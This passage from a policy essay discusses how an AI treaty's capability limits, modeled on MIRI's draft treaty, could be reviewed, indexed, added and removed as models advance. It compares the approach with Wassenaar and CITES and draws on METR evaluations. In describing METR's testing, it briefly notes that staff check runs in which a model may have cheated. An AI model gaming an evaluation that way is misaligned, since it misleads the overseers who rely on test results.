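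Spread is the most likely of these to happen quickly. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate compares countries, but several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so six months is a usable first guess for how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models.

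Suppose a closed model first passes the test for this entry in January, and in July someone publishes an open-weight model that passes it too. From then on, a rule that closed models must refuse such requests stops only people who can't or won't use the open one. But at the current pace, the time horizon of the best closed models has roughly tripled by July, and they may offer much better help. It would probably be sensible then to relax the entry but not remove it. Duties would end for models no more dangerous than the open one and remain for stronger models, and more effort would go into controlling materials.

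MIRI's draft handles older models in a similar way. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. Because many of these are open-weight, the draft doesn't try to stop people from using them. It bans training them further with more than 10^23 operations, which inspectors have a better chance of preventing.

The six-month lag matters even more for additions. A Wassenaar change typically takes 21 months to reach national law. If an addition to the AI list took as long, it would take effect about 15 months after the capability had become freely available.

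| Type of entry | What makes it obsolete | Suggested review |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | More efficient training | Yearly, and after any large jump in efficiency |
| Test score | Models outgrow the test | Every three to seven months |
| Help with weapons | Defences, spread or new evidence | When one of these occurs, and yearly in case nobody noticed |

### How MIRI's draft treaty would revise its limits

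The draft has a fast procedure for emergencies and a slow one for the treaty as a whole. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's director could immediately change the compute limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either member could veto it. Time horizons currently grow by only about 20% in 30 days, so the emergency procedure is fast enough.

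The technical body could also require tests of models trained under the treaty to check whether the limits needed revising. Except in emergencies, it would propose changes, which any council member could veto. A review conference would meet every three years to consider the whole agreement. The conferences for the nuclear and biological weapons treaties meet every five years, and Scher and colleagues say that even the three-year interval "may need to be further shortened". If METR's trend continued, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold between conferences, though a treaty that worked would slow the trend.

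The draft treaty sets no date by which anyone must reconsider a particular limit. The technical body may test models and propose changes, but if it does neither, the limits stay the same. The emergency clause is meant for cases where inaction would be dangerous, which nearly always means tightening limits, whereas loosening one requires the consent of both the United States and China. This is meant to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it, which is a reasonable priority for a ban on superintelligence. Applied to a broader list of AI capabilities, the same rule would let restrictions remain after they are no longer needed, as they can in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

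Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether, such as a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under control, a consensus that the methods used would work on superintelligence, and strong safeguards against misuse. They leave the details open, with no measurable test and no date on which someone must check the conditions, so two governments that disagreed about the state of the research could argue indefinitely.

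### A standing technical body

A permanent staff could review entries all year and, unlike the CITES committees, wouldn't depend on volunteers. Its main constraint would be the supply of people who can test AI models.

A single METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff adapt the software around the model, then launch about 1,000 runs, and several people check the runs in which the model may have cheated. METR says its capacity is limited, and its page on time horizons lists three recent models without a time horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

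If a treaty's list had 20 entries and about 15 new models a year came close enough to the frontier to matter, testing every model against every entry would take 300 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took one team one to two weeks, the work would occupy roughly 6 to 12 teams full time. Reviewing the list itself would only require testing the best closed model and the best open-weight model against each entry twice a year. Those 80 evaluations would occupy two or three teams. A treaty body could afford that, but it would compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

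Designing new evaluations is the most skilled part of this work, and AI can't yet do it. METR asked models to design some, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models may help run tests and sort results, but people will have to design the replacements for outdated tests.

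Access to evidence is another constraint. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a great deal of access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions affected the evidence behind them. A treaty member asked to accept a looser limit on a rival's companies would probably want to see more than that. MIRI's draft instead gives the American and Chinese governments everything relevant to compliance that the technical body learns. Neither government could easily accuse the body of hiding evidence, but each would have to trust the other with its companies' secrets.

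### Event triggers

Members could agree in advance that certain events start a review: the release of an open-weight model that passes an entry's test, a leading model's near-perfect score on that test, a large jump in training efficiency or a serious incident. For weapons entries, these triggers make more sense than any fixed interval. They also spare staff from re-examining entries for which nothing has changed.

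However, if the release of an open-weight model automatically removed an entry, a company that disliked a control could end it by publishing a model. A government could do the same to free its own industry from the control. Such a release should therefore only trigger a review, and the reviewers should be able to keep the entry for stronger models.

Some entries also become obsolete without any event that would trigger a review. No one announces that a capability has turned out to be harmless, just as nothing in the trade records marked the extinction of the Atitlán grebe. A list that uses triggers therefore also needs a fixed review date as a backup.

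### Indexing

With indexing, members would not have to negotiate each change to a compute limit or a test score. The 1979 American law was meant to do the same for computers. The difficulty for AI is choosing the rate.

Suppose members had set a limit of 5 hours in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. A year later, the limit would have been about 16 hours if indexed to METR's long-run trend of a doubling every seven months, or about 50 hours if indexed to a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's figure for November 2026, on a changed set of tasks, was up to 27 hours, between the two. Both rates come from METR's data, but the resulting limits differ by a factor of three after one year.

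Experts can't reliably pick the right rate either. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. An indexing rule would therefore need regular correction. It could replace the small adjustments between reviews, but not the reviews themselves.

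As with the EU's compute limit, members would also have to choose whether to raise the limit to cover only the leading models, or lower it, by a factor of three a year on the 2024 estimate, to hold a fixed level of danger. An entry for help with weapons has no quantity to index. If its limit rose with the abilities of the leading models, the treaty would permit more dangerous help every year.

### Adding faster than removing

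Companies lose some months of sales if members restrict a harmless capability. Wrongly lifting a restriction can be harder to reverse, because a developer may publish the weights of a model with that capability, and restoring the entry would not undo the release. This is a reason to add entries within weeks and take longer over removals.

A list run this way will tend to grow, as the CITES Appendices have. The 30-day rule in MIRI's draft suggests a partial remedy, in which the technical body can add an entry at once but the addition lapses unless members confirm it. A broader list would need a longer period, because 30 days leaves time for at most two to four evaluations in a row. The voting rule for confirmation would also have to prevent any single government from blocking an urgent addition.

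Before removing an entry, members could suspend its duties while staff kept testing models against it. If the danger turned out to be real, the duties could resume without a new negotiation. CITES uses a similar trial period of about six years for species leaving Appendix I. Six years of AI progress at the current pace is 20 doublings, so a trial of about seven months, or two doublings, would be more proportionate. Suspension wouldn't protect against a model published during the trial, so for the most dangerous entries, members could keep the ban on publishing weights until the trial ended and suspend only the other duties.

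Frequent changes also make planning harder. A company may prepare a large training run for months and then find that a new limit applies. Members could let changes take effect only on fixed dates and exempt runs that inspectors have already approved, with an exception for emergencies. But two fixed dates a year can add up to six months to the total delay, leaving about one of the 7.2 months for everything else. Four dates a year would add at most three months and are probably the better compromise.

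### A duty to decide on each entry

Under MIRI's draft, as on the existing lists, an entry stays if nobody acts. A treaty could instead require officials to decide by a set date whether to keep, relax, suspend or remove each entry, and to publish the evidence as far as secrecy allows. This would have forced a decision on the grebe. Officials facing hundreds of entries could still copy last year's reasons, so the requirement works best if the list is short, or if a random sample of entries gets a thorough check each year and the rest get a brief one.

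Regular decisions also give companies regular opportunities to lobby. Companies should still be able to request a review and submit evidence, because exporters are the main reason Wassenaar entries come up for removal. But someone else has to check that evidence, as the faulty sales forecast behind the American computer limit of 2002 showed. An AI treaty could have its technical staff check the evidence before each decision and publish who asked for each change.

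Members would still have to agree on what happens if they miss the deadline or can't reach a decision. If the entry expires by default, any member able to block renewal can remove it, as reportedly happened to Wassenaar's encryption limit. If it stays by default, any member able to block removal can keep it indefinitely. The default could differ by type of entry. A score based on a test that is no longer useful can safely expire, since a replacement is usually in preparation and an entry that nobody can measure offers no protection. An entry for help with weapons should stay until a qualified majority votes to remove it, so that one government's veto or a missed meeting can't decide the outcome.
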